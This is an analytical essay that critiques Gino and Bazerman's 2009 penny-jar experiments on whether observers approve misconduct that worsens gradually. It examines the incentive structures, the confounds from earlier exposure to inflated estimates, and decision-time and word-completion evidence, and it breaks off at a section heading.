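# Whether observers overlook misconduct that worsens gradually

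## The claim and what a test of it needs

Behavioural ethics is the study of how people actually make ethical decisions and judge those of others, rather than how they should. It draws on psychology and decision-making research. *Behavioral Ethics* (Bazerman and Gino, 2012) presents much of the field as an attempt to understand why good people sometimes do bad things, in some cases without knowing it.

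One claim from this field is that people who check the work of others, such as auditors, inspectors and supervisors, approve misconduct that builds up in small steps but would reject the same misconduct if it came all at once. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, named this the slippery-slope effect and reported four laboratory experiments in which it appeared. The claim is far from settled, because later attempts to repeat the result failed and Bazerman said in February 2025 that he no longer stands by the paper. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) examines a different question, whether a wrongdoer's own small infractions lead to larger ones.

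Gino and Bazerman illustrated the claim in their 2009 paper with an audit. An accountant at a well-known firm audits a large corporation with a strong reputation, which pays the firm tens of millions of dollars in fees each year. In one version, the accountant sees and approves three years of clean, high-quality financial statements. In the fourth year, the corporation suddenly stretches the law and in certain areas breaks it. In the other version, only the first year is clean. In year two, the corporation stretches the law in a few areas without appearing to break it. In year three, it goes a bit further, and some of its accounting decisions possibly violate federal standards. By year four, its conduct is the same as in the abrupt version. Gino and Bazerman believed that the accountant would be much less likely to refuse to sign the year-four statements in the gradual version.

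The fees give the accountant a reason to ignore misconduct, but they are the same in both versions, so they cannot by themselves explain why her response would differ. The way the accounts change over time must also matter, and it could do so in more than one way. By year four, the accountant in the gradual version has had time to get used to aggressive accounts. She has also signed year-three accounts that may already have been illegal, so refusing to sign now would invite questions about last year's signature, which the accountant in the abrupt version would not face.

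### Where the idea came from

The main explanation goes back to Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Ethical Fading* (2004). The paper describes how self-deception lets people act in their own interest while believing that they have kept to their principles, because the ethical side of the decision fades into the background. Tenbrunsel and Messick list the slippery slope as one of four things that make this easier, along with euphemistic language, mistakes about causes, and the way people picture themselves.

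The relevant part of Gino and Bazerman's explanation is the "induction mechanism", in which people use past actions as benchmarks when they evaluate new ones. If the behaviour they saw before was ethical and acceptable, they also accept behaviour that is similar or only slightly different.

Suppose that misstating profits by more than 10 per cent counts as a breach, and that a change of up to 5 points from the year before does not stand out. Over four years, the gradual client misstates its profits by 0, 4, 8 and 12 per cent, and the abrupt client by 0, 0, 0 and 12 per cent. An auditor who applies the 10 per cent limit rejects both clients' accounts in year four. An auditor who only compares each year with the last rejects the abrupt client's accounts but approves the gradual client's, because 12 is only 4 points more than 8. If the gradual client kept adding 4 points a year, the second auditor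 would still be approving its accounts in year eleven, when the misstatement would reach 40 per cent.

These auditors differ in their reference point, the level against which they compare a new case. It can be a fixed rule or recent experience. When it is recent experience, a slow change in the client's conduct shifts the auditor's standard in the same direction.

In Gino and Bazerman's wording, the benchmark has to be behaviour that the observer found acceptable. An auditor who refuses the abrupt client's accounts in year four should therefore refuse them again if the client files the same accounts in year five. If she accepts them, then exposure alone can change her standard, even without small steps, and the gradual path matters somewhat less.

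Gino and Bazerman also drew on writing about how corruption becomes routine. Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, describe three processes that reinforce one another. An initial corrupt act becomes part of an organisation's structures and procedures, people develop self-serving justifications for it, and newcomers learn to see it as permissible if not desirable. Anand said in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* that in most instances "the behavior creeps up on people".

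Tenbrunsel and Messick wrote about people who deceive themselves over their own decisions, and Ashforth and Anand wrote about people inside a corrupt organisation. Gino and Bazerman extended the idea to people who observe and sign off on others' conduct. This is a substantial extension because an employee who pads the books has a stake in believing that padding is harmless, whereas an outside checker may have no stake or a different one, as the auditor with the lucrative client does. Gino and Bazerman noted that the work on routine offered no empirical evidence that the processes it described exist, so the case for the effect in observers had to come almost entirely from the new experiments.

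They also offered a metaphor, the old tale of the frog that leaps out of boiling water but stays and cooks if the water warms slowly. The tale is mostly false of real frogs. The zoologist Victor Hutchison called it "definitely an urban myth" in The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007). A few German experimenters in the 1870s reported frogs that stayed put under extremely slow heating, but healthy frogs get out at the faster rates used in modern tests.

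### Three things that "accepting" can mean

The auditor who signs in year four has accepted the accounts, but she could be in at least three states of mind. She may not have noticed that the accounts changed, she may have noticed and judged the result acceptable, or she may think the accounts are wrong and sign anyway.

A more everyday case shows why it matters which of these is true. A café manager signs every weekly timesheet from the employee who closes up in the evening. The employee adds five minutes to each shift in January, ten in February and so on, and by December he claims an hour a night that he did not work.

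If she has not noticed the growth, the owner can make it visible by putting a January sheet next to a December one. She will probably see the problem at once.

That comparison does little if she already knows the claims have grown and has come to see padding a claim by an hour as one of the perks of a late shift. In that case she needs a fixed limit set in January, or a second opinion from a manager at another branch who has no history with this employee.

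If she regards the claims as theft but signs because she cannot find anyone else to work evenings, or because she dreads an argument, the comparison and the written limit would only confirm what she already thinks. The owner has to make it easier for her to refuse. He could hire a backup closer, give the decision to someone else, or promise not to hold her earlier signatures against her.

In an intermediate case, the manager sees the hours rise and concludes that closing the café takes longer than it used to. This is a belief shift, a change in what the person who approves the hours thinks is true. The manager is no more tolerant of padding than before, but she now has a false belief about how long the man works. The record of when the alarm went on each night would correct that belief, whereas a talk about honesty would not, because she already disapproves of false claims and doesn't think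 she is looking at one.

Bazerman and Gino describe a 1986 model by the psychologist James Rest that draws these distinctions. It divides moral conduct into four steps: awareness, judgment, intention and behaviour. A person can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The manager who misses the growth fails at awareness, the one who notices it but sees nothing wrong fails at judgment, and the one who signs what she thinks is theft fails at intention.

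The older research on whistle-blowing mostly assumed the last of these. As Gino and Bazerman describe it, observers in that literature notice wrongdoing, regard it as unacceptable, and weigh the consequences of speaking up. The second hypothesis of their 2009 paper was that "implicit biases", meaning processes that run without awareness or intention, also keep observers from noticing gradual erosion. They drew a parallel with research on vision, where people often miss slow changes in front of their eyes. Yet near the end of the paper they conceded that their studies could not clearly separate a failure to notice the shift from a failure to interpret it as unethical. This is a large concession, because the paper's title includes the word "unnoticed" and the two failures need different remedies.

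Popular versions of the idea tend to further blur the difference between failing to notice misconduct and growing numb to it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Incrementalism*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, mentions in consecutive sentences that brains are poor at perceiving small changes and that continued exposure to unethical behaviour is desensitising. But a person has to perceive something, at some level, to grow numb to it. A working paper by Bazerman and colleagues handles another distinction better. As summarised in CBS News' *From Baseball to Accounting*, it lists growing comfortable with objectionable behaviour over time separately from ignoring behaviour because recognising it would harm us.

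### What a fair test needs

To test the claim, an experimenter needs people who accept or reject someone else's reports (approvers) and at least two conditions. In the gradual condition, the reports worsen in small steps. In the abrupt condition, they stay acceptable and then jump to the same final level. Four requirements follow from the claim.

**The final behaviour has to be the same.** The claim is about how people react to identical misconduct after different histories, so only reports at the shared final level count as evidence. This condition rarely holds outside the laboratory, where a fraud that grew over ten years will usually differ from a sudden one in size, concealment and the people involved.

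It also helps to include a third group that sees only the final reports. If the gradual group approves more often than the abrupt group, the small steps may have made the gradual group lenient, or the jump may have made the abrupt group more suspicious while the small steps had no effect. Gino and Bazerman compared only the two paths, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The practical lessons differ because, if the second explanation is right, gradual worsening is not especially dangerous and a sudden jump is unusually easy to catch.

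**Observers must be randomly assigned to a path.** In real audits, the path and the auditor influence each other. When misconduct worsens gradually, a strict auditor may object by year two and stop it from going further. The cases that reach year four then disproportionately involve lenient auditors, so a researcher reviewing the files would find gradual misconduct and lax approval together even if gradualness had no effect on anyone. Random assignment removes this problem, provided the experimenter controls the reports and an early rejection does not end the sequence.

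**Both groups need the same exposure to bad cases.** This is hard to arrange because a gradual path nearly always reaches unacceptable conduct before an abrupt one does. In the 2009 design, an estimate counted as acceptable if it fell within 10 per cent of the true value. The gradual group had already seen seven estimates outside that limit when the abrupt group saw its first. A higher approval rate in the gradual group could therefore come from the small steps or from having seen more bad estimates.

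One remedy is to add a group that sees the same reports as the gradual group, but with those before the final level shuffled. If small steps matter, the gradual group should still approve more. The shuffled sequence contains jumps, which may raise suspicion, so an experimenter might add another group whose reports jump early and stay high. Neither control is perfect, but an effect that appeared in comparisons with both groups would be hard to attribute to exposure.

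Past approvals also complicate the test, because approvers in the gradual condition have more chances to sign something bad and then feel bound by it, like the auditor who signed in year three. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because participants choose what to approve. Letting some participants see the early reports without ruling on them would show how much of any effect depends on having signed.

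**The measure has to separate the meanings of acceptance.** A count of signatures cannot do this. All four versions of the café manager sign, and they differ only in how they would answer other questions:

| The manager's state of mind | Have the claims grown? | Are the hours false? | Is it wrong to claim them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not perceived the change | No | No | Has not considered it |
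| Belief shift | Yes | No | No, he worked them |
| Sees the padding and finds it acceptable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thinks it wrong and signs anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An experimenter can ask approvers these questions directly, and can also vary how they are paid. Someone paid only for correct verdicts gains nothing by approving a report she believes is false. If the gradual group still approves more often under those terms, the likelier explanations are that its members missed the change or came to believe the reports.

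Asking people whether the claims have grown prompts them to look back and check, so the questions have to come after the last decision or go to a random subset of each group. Gino and Bazerman left questions about ethics out of their first experiment for fear of arousing suspicion, and put them to a separate sample instead. That sample rated exaggerated estimates as less ethical. But its members had not been through either the gradual or the abrupt condition, so their answers could not show whether small steps had changed what anybody noticed, believed or tolerated.

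## The penny-jar experiment: gradual and abrupt inflation compared

In the first of their four experiments, Gino and Bazerman simulated an audit using jars of pennies. Seventy-six people, most of them students, decided whether to approve other people's estimates of the money in each jar, working in a university computer laboratory in the north-eastern United States. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the estimates rise from $10 to $14 by about 40 cents a round. The other half saw ten accurate estimates and then a jump to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups judged identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent.

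### How the game worked

Participants received $10 for turning up and could earn up to $25 more. Each session began with practice pictures of three jars, which the experimenters told them held $9.75, $10.50 and $11.25. People tend to underestimate the money in a jar, and the practice was meant to reduce that tendency. It also gave everyone a fixed standard of comparison. An estimate of $14, for example, was $2.75 more than the fullest practice jar held.

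Three phases of 16 rounds followed. In Phase 1, participants were estimators, who looked at a new picture each round and guessed how much money the jar held, from $0 to $18. In Phases 2 and 3 they were approvers, and each picture came with an estimate beneath it. To accept the estimate, an approver pressed a "SIGN" button, which put her signature on a document stating that she honestly believed the estimate was accurate to within 10 per cent. To reject it, she pressed "NO". The experimenters required a signature to make the ethical side of approving vivid.

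Only Phase 2 tested the claim. The experimenters had written its estimates in advance, whereas the estimates in Phase 3 were guesses that other participants had made in Phase 1 of the same session. Approvers did not know which source the estimates came from, so Gino and Bazerman could use a prepared sequence without lying about its origin.

Every jar in Phase 2 held within a few cents of $10. The experimenters always used the same jar, so that its shape could not bias anyone, and added a small random error to the amounts because round figures might have aroused suspicion. The estimates then ran as follows in selected rounds:

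| Round | True value | Gradual condition | Abrupt condition | Overstatement in the gradual condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.01 | $10.01 | $10.01 | 0% |
| 3 | $10.04 | $10.84 | $10.04 | 8% |
| 4 | $10.01 | $11.21 | $10.01 | 12% |
| 7 | $10.04 | $12.44 | $10.04 | 24% |
| 10 | $9.99 | $13.59 | $9.99 | 36% |
| 11 | $10.02 | $14.02 | $14.02 | 40% |
| 16 | $10.03 | $14.03 | $14.03 | 40% |

In Round 11, the estimate rose from the previous round by 43 cents in the gradual condition and by $4.03 in the abrupt condition. Both groups saw the same estimates from Round 11 to Round 16. Approvers who rejected an estimate still went on to the next one, so strict approvers could not drop out of the comparison as they might in a real audit. Participants got no feedback until the experiment was over, so they could not learn from a penalty that they were approving estimates too readily.

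### What a signature was worth

The pay scheme gave approvers a conflict of interest, modelled on that of an auditor who profits from keeping a client happy. When an approver accepted an estimate, the estimator earned 8 per cent of it and the approver earned 4 per cent. Neither earned anything from a rejected estimate, so estimators had a reason to guess high. In one round out of ten, chosen at random, the computer checked the estimate, and an approver who had accepted one outside the 10 per cent limit lost $5. Everyone knew these rules.

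Take an approver who is certain that an estimate of X dollars is inflated. If she signs, she earns 0.04X and runs a one-in-ten risk of losing $5:

expected gain from signing = 0.04X − (0.10 × $5) = 0.04X − $0.50

An approver who signs for an estimate she knows to be inflated breaks even on average at $12.50, loses money below that figure and gains above it. At $14 she earns 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, a gain of 6 cents. Gino and Bazerman do not say whether a penalised approver also forfeited her 4 per cent. If she did, the expected gain at $14 falls to less than half a cent.

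The payment scheme rewarded large exaggerations more than small ones. The experimenters had in mind watchdogs who are tempted to overlook small infractions but face a heavy penalty for allowing a lot of cheating. However, the $5 penalty was the same whether an estimate was 12 or 40 per cent too high, while the approver's cut grew with the estimate. Knowingly approving an estimate of $11.21 in Round 4 cost her about 5 cents on average, while knowingly approving $14 earned her 6 cents.

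Few approvers can have been certain whether an estimate was outside the limit. If an approver thinks the probability that it was is q, signing is worth 0.04X − 0.50q on average. At $14 this is positive for any q, since q cannot exceed 1. An approver who cared only about her average earnings would therefore have signed all six final estimates in either condition, whatever she thought was in the jar.

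Most people did not behave like that, but a cautious person could have refused to sign because of the financial risk, without any thought of ethics. Signing for a $14 estimate meant a 90 per cent chance of gaining 56 cents and a 10 per cent chance of losing $4.44. Somebody who signed all six would gain 36 cents on average and have a 47 per cent chance of at least one penalty, if Phase 2 counted towards her pay. The experimenters paid for Phase 1 and for either Phase 2 or Phase 3, chosen in advance.

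The terms were identical for both groups, so they don't explain why the groups differed. They do make approvals harder to interpret. Approvers had a weak financial incentive to sign, so an approver might have signed because she believed the estimate or because she was willing to gamble on one she disbelieved.

### The results

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people in groups of 38:

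| Round | Gradual group approving | Abrupt group approving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 (26%) | 1 (3%) | 9 people |
| 12 | 23 (61%) | 9 (24%) | 14 people |
| 13 | 20 (53%) | 11 (29%) | 9 people |
| 14 | 23 (61%) | 12 (32%) | 11 people |
| 15 | 19 (50%) | 8 (21%) | 11 people |
| 16 | 23 (61%) | 14 (37%) | 9 people |

On average, people in the gradual group approved 3.11 of the six estimates, and people in the abrupt group approved 1.45. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation among individuals, gave t = 3.75, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. The difference is about 0.86 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is large for social psychology. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 38 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.5 extra approvals.

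The number of approvals varied considerably from person to person. If everyone in the gradual group had decided each round independently with the same probability of signing, the standard deviation of approvals per person would have been about 1.2, but it was 2.18. Some people must have signed nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the group average of "about half" is a poor description of most members. The whole difference between the groups could have come from a minority of approvers signing everything instead of nothing.

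Gino and Bazerman also found that participants' own Phase 1 estimates predicted what they approved later. In a statistical model of the final six rounds, each extra dollar in a participant's estimate was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of approval. Adjusting for these estimates still left a gap of 27 percentage points between the groups. The reported t-value for that gap, 6.43, overstates the strength of the evidence. It is close to the value one gets by treating the 456 decisions as if each came from a different person, when 76 people made six each. The earlier figure of 3.75, calculated with each person counted once, is the better guide.

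The link with Phase 1 is hard to interpret. A high guess in that phase could come from someone who thought the jar held a lot of money, or from someone who thought it held $10 but wrote down more because estimators earned more for high figures. The first person might later approve $14 in good faith, while the second might approve it because she expected people to inflate their estimates.

### The exposure problem

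Only the gradual group saw inflated estimates before the jump, seven of them, in Rounds 4 to 10. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of small steps from the effect of earlier exposure to inflated estimates.

Earlier exposure could matter for several reasons unrelated to small steps. An approver who keeps seeing estimates above her own may start to doubt her ability to estimate the pennies. She may get used to inflated figures, as people are said to get used to wrongdoing they meet repeatedly. She may also have had more time to decide that signing is worth the risk.

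The abrupt group offers some evidence that exposure has an effect of its own. Its approval rate rose from 3 per cent in Round 11 to 37 per cent in Round 16, while the estimates stayed within a few cents of $14. At least 13 of its 38 members therefore refused to sign in Round 11 but signed for nearly the same figure in Round 16. The induction mechanism does not explain this change.

Gino and Bazerman suggested that these participants may have adapted to unethical behaviour, or may have second-guessed their own judgment as the high estimates kept coming. The second possibility is a shift in belief, which the lack of feedback would have encouraged, because approvers who began to doubt themselves could not find out that they had been right.

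A rough way to gauge how much of the gap between the groups exposure could explain is to compare them after similar numbers of inflated estimates. In Round 16, the abrupt group had already seen five, and 37 per cent signed. In Round 11, the gradual group had already seen seven, and 26 per cent signed, so on that comparison the small steps gave no advantage. But one round later, when the gradual group had already seen eight, 61 per cent signed, so the answer depends on which round one picks. The amounts of inflation also differed, as the abrupt group's five estimates were all 40 per cent too high and the gradual group's seven were 12 to 36 per cent too high.

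The gap between the groups was nine people in both Round 11 and Round 16. This counts somewhat against exposure as the whole explanation, because the gap should have shrunk over the final six rounds if the abrupt group was merely behind and catching up. With groups of this size, though, the margin of error on a single round's gap is roughly 15 to 22 percentage points, so a moderate amount of catching up could easily have gone undetected.

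Adding a third group might have fixed this, but adding more rounds would not have. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues on people's own cheating that had three groups. Seventy-three students solved maths problems for small cash prizes. One group could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in every round, another could earn nothing until the rate jumped to $2.50 in the third round, and a third had a rate that rose from round to round. In the penny-jar experiment, the equivalent of the first group would have seen estimates of about $14 from Round 1. If its members had also approved around half of the last six estimates, small steps would not have been needed to explain the gradual group's behaviour.

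### The ten rounds before the jump

The approval rates that Gino and Bazerman published begin at Round 11, so they omit the rounds in which the inflation increased gradually. Their explanation requires approvers to accept each small step and then use it as the benchmark for the next, and the tables do not show whether that happened.

The figures for Round 11 make the omission more serious. Only 10 of the 38 people in the gradual group approved the $14.02 estimate, although it was only 43 cents above the one before. In the next round the estimate was a cent lower and 23 people approved it. The authors noticed that approval rose after Round 11 in both conditions, and saw the same pattern in two of their three follow-up experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggested that participants might have rewarded estimators who crossed ethical boundaries slightly, or might have become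 less sensitive to repeated violations.

Neither explanation fits the gradual group well. An estimate 40 per cent above the true value was as large a violation in Round 12 as in Round 11. These participants had also been seeing violations since Round 4, so it would be strange if the ninth one more than doubled the number willing to sign.

However, Round 12 was the first round since the start in which the gradual group's estimate had not gone up. Approvers who compared each estimate with the last may have been wary while the figures were climbing and relaxed when they levelled off. The abrupt group may have relaxed for the same reason, since its estimate also held steady for the first time after the jump. This explanation would count against the claim, because it would mean that most of the gradual group was reacting to 40-cent steps that were supposed to go unnoticed. Another possibility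 is that the jar in Round 11 looked emptier than the others, since each round used a different photograph.

The missing rounds would help to choose between these accounts. If most of the gradual group had kept signing through Round 10, the low figure in Round 11 would look like an anomaly. If most had been refusing since about Round 5, the approvals in Round 12 and after could not have resulted from accepting a series of small steps. A dip in approvals in Rounds 4 to 7 would have been a sign that approvers were calculating their payoffs. An approver who knew the true values and wanted only to maximise her average earnings would have signed in Rounds 1 to 3, refused in Rounds 4 to 7, when the estimates were inflated but still below $12.50, and signed again from Round 8.

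Bazerman cannot supply these figures. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint papers, he reported that he never had access to the raw data from this experiment.

### Whether anyone saw misconduct

The claim concerns unethical behaviour, and a wrong guess about pennies is not obviously unethical. Gino and Bazerman surveyed a separate sample of 36 people from the same pool about ethics. The respondents looked at seven of the pictures, each with an estimate, and rated on seven-point scales how acceptable, appropriate and ethical the estimate was. They also judged how far it was from the truth. They tended to rate estimates they thought less accurate as less ethical, with a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

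That is a moderate relationship. Perceived inaccuracy accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the ethics ratings (0.43 squared), which means many respondents could have thought an estimate was poor but seen nothing unethical about it. The correlation also does not show where on the scale the ratings fell. It could have arisen even if respondents rated the accurate estimates very ethical and the inflated ones fairly ethical, and the paper gives no average rating for the inflated estimates that would rule this out.

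The survey also described the estimators' pay differently. Its respondents learned that estimators had earned money for accuracy, whereas estimators in the main experiment earned more for higher figures. Someone who overshoots when paid for accuracy hurts only herself, which hardly seems unethical. Respondents may have used "ethical" loosely to mean "good", which would also explain why their ratings of acceptability and appropriateness were so closely related (a correlation of 0.86). Approvers in the main experiment knew that estimators profited from guessing high, so they had more reason to suspect dishonesty. They also had more reason to excuse it, because they had just been estimators themselves.

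It is unclear whether approvers thought they were seeing one person's conduct get worse. In the audit example, the accountant deals with the same client for four years. In the laboratory, the approver saw 16 estimates that might have come from the experimenter or from a fellow participant, and Gino and Bazerman do not report telling her that one person had made them all. If she assumed that each estimate came from a different person, she saw the estimates rise but did not see anyone become less honest.

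The approver's own signature is the clearest candidate for misconduct, because it was false if she did not believe the estimate. Gino and Bazerman defined unethical behaviour in their studies as accepting exaggerated estimates and increasing one's payoff by doing so. That definition covers both a person who signs for $14 while thinking that the jar holds $10 and a person who has looked carefully and come to the wrong answer. Anyone who thought that a jar held $12.73 or more could sign for $14 without misstating her belief, since $14 is within 10 per cent of that amount.

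The gradual group may have contained more people like that, after ten rounds in which the estimates for very similar jars kept rising. The first experiment recorded only whether approvers signed. In the second, the experimenters asked approvers for their own estimates of what the jars held.

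## Three follow-up experiments on why approvers said yes

Gino and Bazerman asked for these estimates in Study 2 to learn whether the gradual group had come to believe the inflated figures. In Study 3 they removed the money that approvers earned by signing, and in Study 4 they paid approvers for correct verdicts instead. The gradual group approved more inflated estimates in all three studies. Bazerman no longer stands by any of these experiments, so any conclusion drawn from them depends on the published figures being sound.

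| Experiment and approvers' pay | People | Gradual group approving | Abrupt group approving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, paid for approving | 74 | 43% | 12% | 31 points |
| Study 3, paid for approving | 73 | 58% | 32% | 26 points |
| Study 3, flat fee | 75 | 31% | 15% | 16 points |
| Study 4, paid for correct verdicts | 65 | 19% | 3% | 16 points |

The Study 2 rates cover Rounds 11 and 12, and the others cover Rounds 11 to 16. For Study 3, Gino and Bazerman's text gives 56 and 16 per cent, where the table has 58 and 15. The figures in the text look like slips, because their round-by-round figures and significance tests both match the table.

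### What approvers thought the jars held

In the first 12 rounds of Study 2, participants judged the same estimates as in the first experiment, including two of about $14. In Rounds 13 to 16, they saw only the jars, which still held about $10, and guessed the amounts themselves. On average, the gradual group guessed $11.14 and the abrupt group guessed $10.23.

If those guesses were sincere, the gradual condition changed what approvers believed, without necessarily making them more tolerant of false estimates.

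However, the guesses reflected how the experimenters paid for them as well as what people believed. A guess earned 8 per cent of its value if it fell within 10 per cent of the truth, and nothing otherwise. Someone certain that a jar held $10 would do best to guess $11, which would earn 88 cents rather than 80. In principle, people who believed that the jars held about $10.13 could have produced an average guess of $11.14.

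The amount by which a person should exaggerate to earn the most depends on how sure she is, since a guess that overshoots the limit earns nothing. Someone whose belief is centred on $10 with a standard deviation of $1 maximises her expected pay by guessing about $10.15, only 15 cents above her honest estimate. Most people looking at a jar of pennies are probably at least that unsure, and both groups faced the same rule, so the rule alone is unlikely to have produced a gap of 91 cents.

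It could have contributed if the gradual group felt freer to exploit it. Gino and Bazerman themselves suggested that these participants may have thought they could get away with an inflated guess. They expected Studies 3 and 4 to rule this out, but they did not ask participants in either study to guess after seeing the inflated estimates. A fixed payment for any guess within 10 per cent of the truth would have been a cleaner test.

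Even if the guesses were sincere, they were too low to explain most of the approvals. In Round 13, the gradual group's guesses averaged $11.38, with a standard deviation of $1.70. An estimate of $14 is within 10 per cent of the true amount only if that amount is at least $12.73. If the guesses followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the group guessed that much or more. Yet 59 per cent had signed for $14.01 one round earlier. Many of them apparently signed for a figure that their own guesses implied was too high, which is not surprising, since they were paid for signing.

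Gino and Bazerman also concluded that participants did not fully believe the estimates. They pointed to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm one allows less severely than harm one causes. A person with this bias might let someone else's inflated figure pass but hesitate to write one herself.

It is also unclear whether small steps were needed to shift anyone's belief. The 12 estimates shown to the gradual group averaged $12.17, while those shown to the abrupt group averaged $10.67. Participants who treated other people's estimates as clues to the jars' contents would therefore have guessed higher in the gradual group, even if the estimates had come in a random order. This is the same exposure problem as in the first experiment, and Study 2 had no third group to deal with it. The gap between the groups' guesses narrowed from $1.19 in Round 13 to 85 cents in Round 16. That might mean the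 influence faded once people stopped seeing others' figures, but with 37 people in each group it could also be noise.

### Taking away the payment for signing

Study 3 tested whether approvers were knowingly signing false estimates for money. Gino and Bazerman randomly assigned 148 people to four groups, combining the two paths with two kinds of pay. Half the participants were paid as in the first experiment. The other half received $20, including the fee for turning up, whatever they approved.

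People paid for approving accepted 2.67 of the last six estimates on average, compared with 1.37 for people on the flat fee. The difference between the gradual and abrupt conditions was almost as large, with averages of 2.66 and 1.39. That gap was smaller among people on the flat fee, at 16 percentage points compared with 26 among those paid for approving, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

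Since a gap remained when approvers had nothing to gain, Gino and Bazerman reasonably concluded that calculated self-interest could not be the whole explanation. Many other explanations remain possible, including a shift in belief. An approver who has come to think that the jars hold more will approve more whether or not anyone pays her to.

The flat-fee version of the experiment best excluded greed among approvers, because they had no financial reason to approve. But it also removed most of the grounds for seeing misconduct, which makes the result harder to connect with ethics. Every participant also played the estimator in Phase 1, and someone on a flat fee earned nothing extra for a high estimate. Approvers therefore had no reason to think that an estimator would exaggerate on purpose, and an honest mistake was the natural explanation for a figure that looked too high.

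### Whether the approvers were unaware

Gino and Bazerman also used Study 3 to test their second hypothesis, that people accept gradual misconduct partly without being aware of it. They tested this indirectly, by measuring how long approvers took to decide and looking at what words they formed from fragments after the last round.

#### Decision times

Over the last six rounds, approvers averaged 5.63 seconds per decision in the gradual condition and 7.38 seconds in the abrupt condition. Gino and Bazerman took the faster decisions as evidence of an automatic process, reasoning that automatic judgments take less time than conscious ones.

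But decisions can be fast for other reasons. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how easily this kind of argument goes wrong. They had 25 people choose 70 times between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. This difference, which could be taken as evidence that selfishness is intuitive, disappeared when the researchers compared choices in which the preference was equally strong. The options had included more cases in which people strongly preferred the selfish one. In another experiment, the researchers reproduced, eliminated or reversed a published link between speed and selfishness by changing how much it cost people to cooperate.

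The gradual group may have had easier decisions. An approver who half believes an estimate of $14 can sign with little struggle, while one who has just seen ten accurate estimates followed by a jump of $4 has to work out what happened and decide whether to take the money. The gradual group had also had more practice, since by Round 11 its members had been judging inflated estimates for seven rounds.

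However, the approval rates do not clearly support the idea that the decisions were easier. People are usually slowest when torn between two options, and among those paid for approving, the gradual group was closer to an even split than the abrupt group (58 against 32 per cent), so it might have been expected to decide more slowly. But a group can also split evenly because half its members always sign and half never do, in which case nobody is torn. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on each person's decisions and decision times.

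Another result from Study 3 gives some support to the idea of conflict. The payment for approving made people slower in the abrupt condition but had no detectable effect in the gradual condition, although the evidence that the effect differed between conditions was marginal (p = 0.06). Payment should slow people down when it conflicts with their judgment, but not when they think an estimate is accurate, because then honesty and profit both favour signing.

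Other researchers have interpreted decision times mainly in terms of conflict. Evans, Dillon and Rand, in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015), found that people took longest over intermediate choices between selfishness and cooperation, and attributed this to conflict between the options. A commentary on the work by Krajbich and colleagues accepted much of their criticism but defended some uses of decision times. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, in *Rethinking fast and slow* (2016), cited problems in which a stereotype suggests one answer and the statistics suggest another. Whichever answer people give, they take longer than on problems without this conflict. Pennycook and colleagues argued that some people who answer quickly have not noticed the conflict.

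The gradual group's speed is probably the best evidence for Gino and Bazerman's reading, since it could mean that its members did not notice a conflict between the estimate and the jar. But they would also have noticed no conflict if they had sincerely revised their view of what was in the jar, so the times cannot show whether they were unaware or had changed their minds.

It is also not clear that 5.63 seconds is too short for conscious thought. It is about twice as long as people took to divide money in the experiment by Krajbich and colleagues. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of work on decision times, mentions the general problem that the faster of two conditions may still be slow enough for deliberation.

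#### Word completions

After Phase 2, participants completed 12 word fragments, each of which could become either a word related to unethical behaviour or a neutral one. For example, "F R _ _ _" could become "fraud" or "fruit". The gradual group produced an average of 0.96 words related to unethical behaviour, compared with 1.34 in the abrupt group. Gino and Bazerman took this as evidence that misconduct was less on the gradual group's mind.

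That may well be right, and it is a little surprising, because the gradual group had seen 13 estimates outside the 10 per cent limit and the abrupt group only six. If seeing inflated figures were enough to make people think of cheating, the gradual group should have produced more such words. But a person who believes the figures has no reason to think about fraud. The abrupt group had rejected most of the last six estimates, and people who have just rejected several inflated claims are likely to have dishonesty in mind.

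The task also had weaknesses as a measure. In *A framework for developing word fragment completion tasks*, Koopman, Howe and colleagues (2013) say such tasks measure how readily an idea comes to mind. They recommend pilot tests, a repeat test to check reliability, and a neutral group to show which words people produce anyway. People in the neutral group should complete each fragment with a target word between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. This advice appeared four years after the penny-jar experiments, so Gino and Bazerman could not have followed it, but it helps to show what their result leaves uncertain.

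Participants in Study 3 produced target words for only about one fragment in ten, and the groups differed by only about four-tenths of a word per person. No group saw accurate estimates throughout, so the gradual path may have kept thoughts of cheating away, or the sudden jump may have provoked them. Two judges agreed almost perfectly about which words counted, but this does not show that a participant would score similarly on another day.

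Gino and Bazerman also gave two accounts of the task's purpose that are hard to reconcile. They predicted that the gradual group would produce fewer words about unethical behaviour, but later in the paper they wrote that the task tested whether the gradual condition was more likely to activate thoughts of relaxed ethical standards. By the second account, more words about unethical behaviour from the gradual group could also have counted as support.

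People who produced more of these words also took longer to decide, with a correlation of 0.18. This adds little, because the abrupt group produced more of the words and took longer. Those group differences alone would create a correlation of about 0.11, even if words and times were unrelated within each group. The remainder is small enough to be chance in a sample of this size.

#### Unaware of what?

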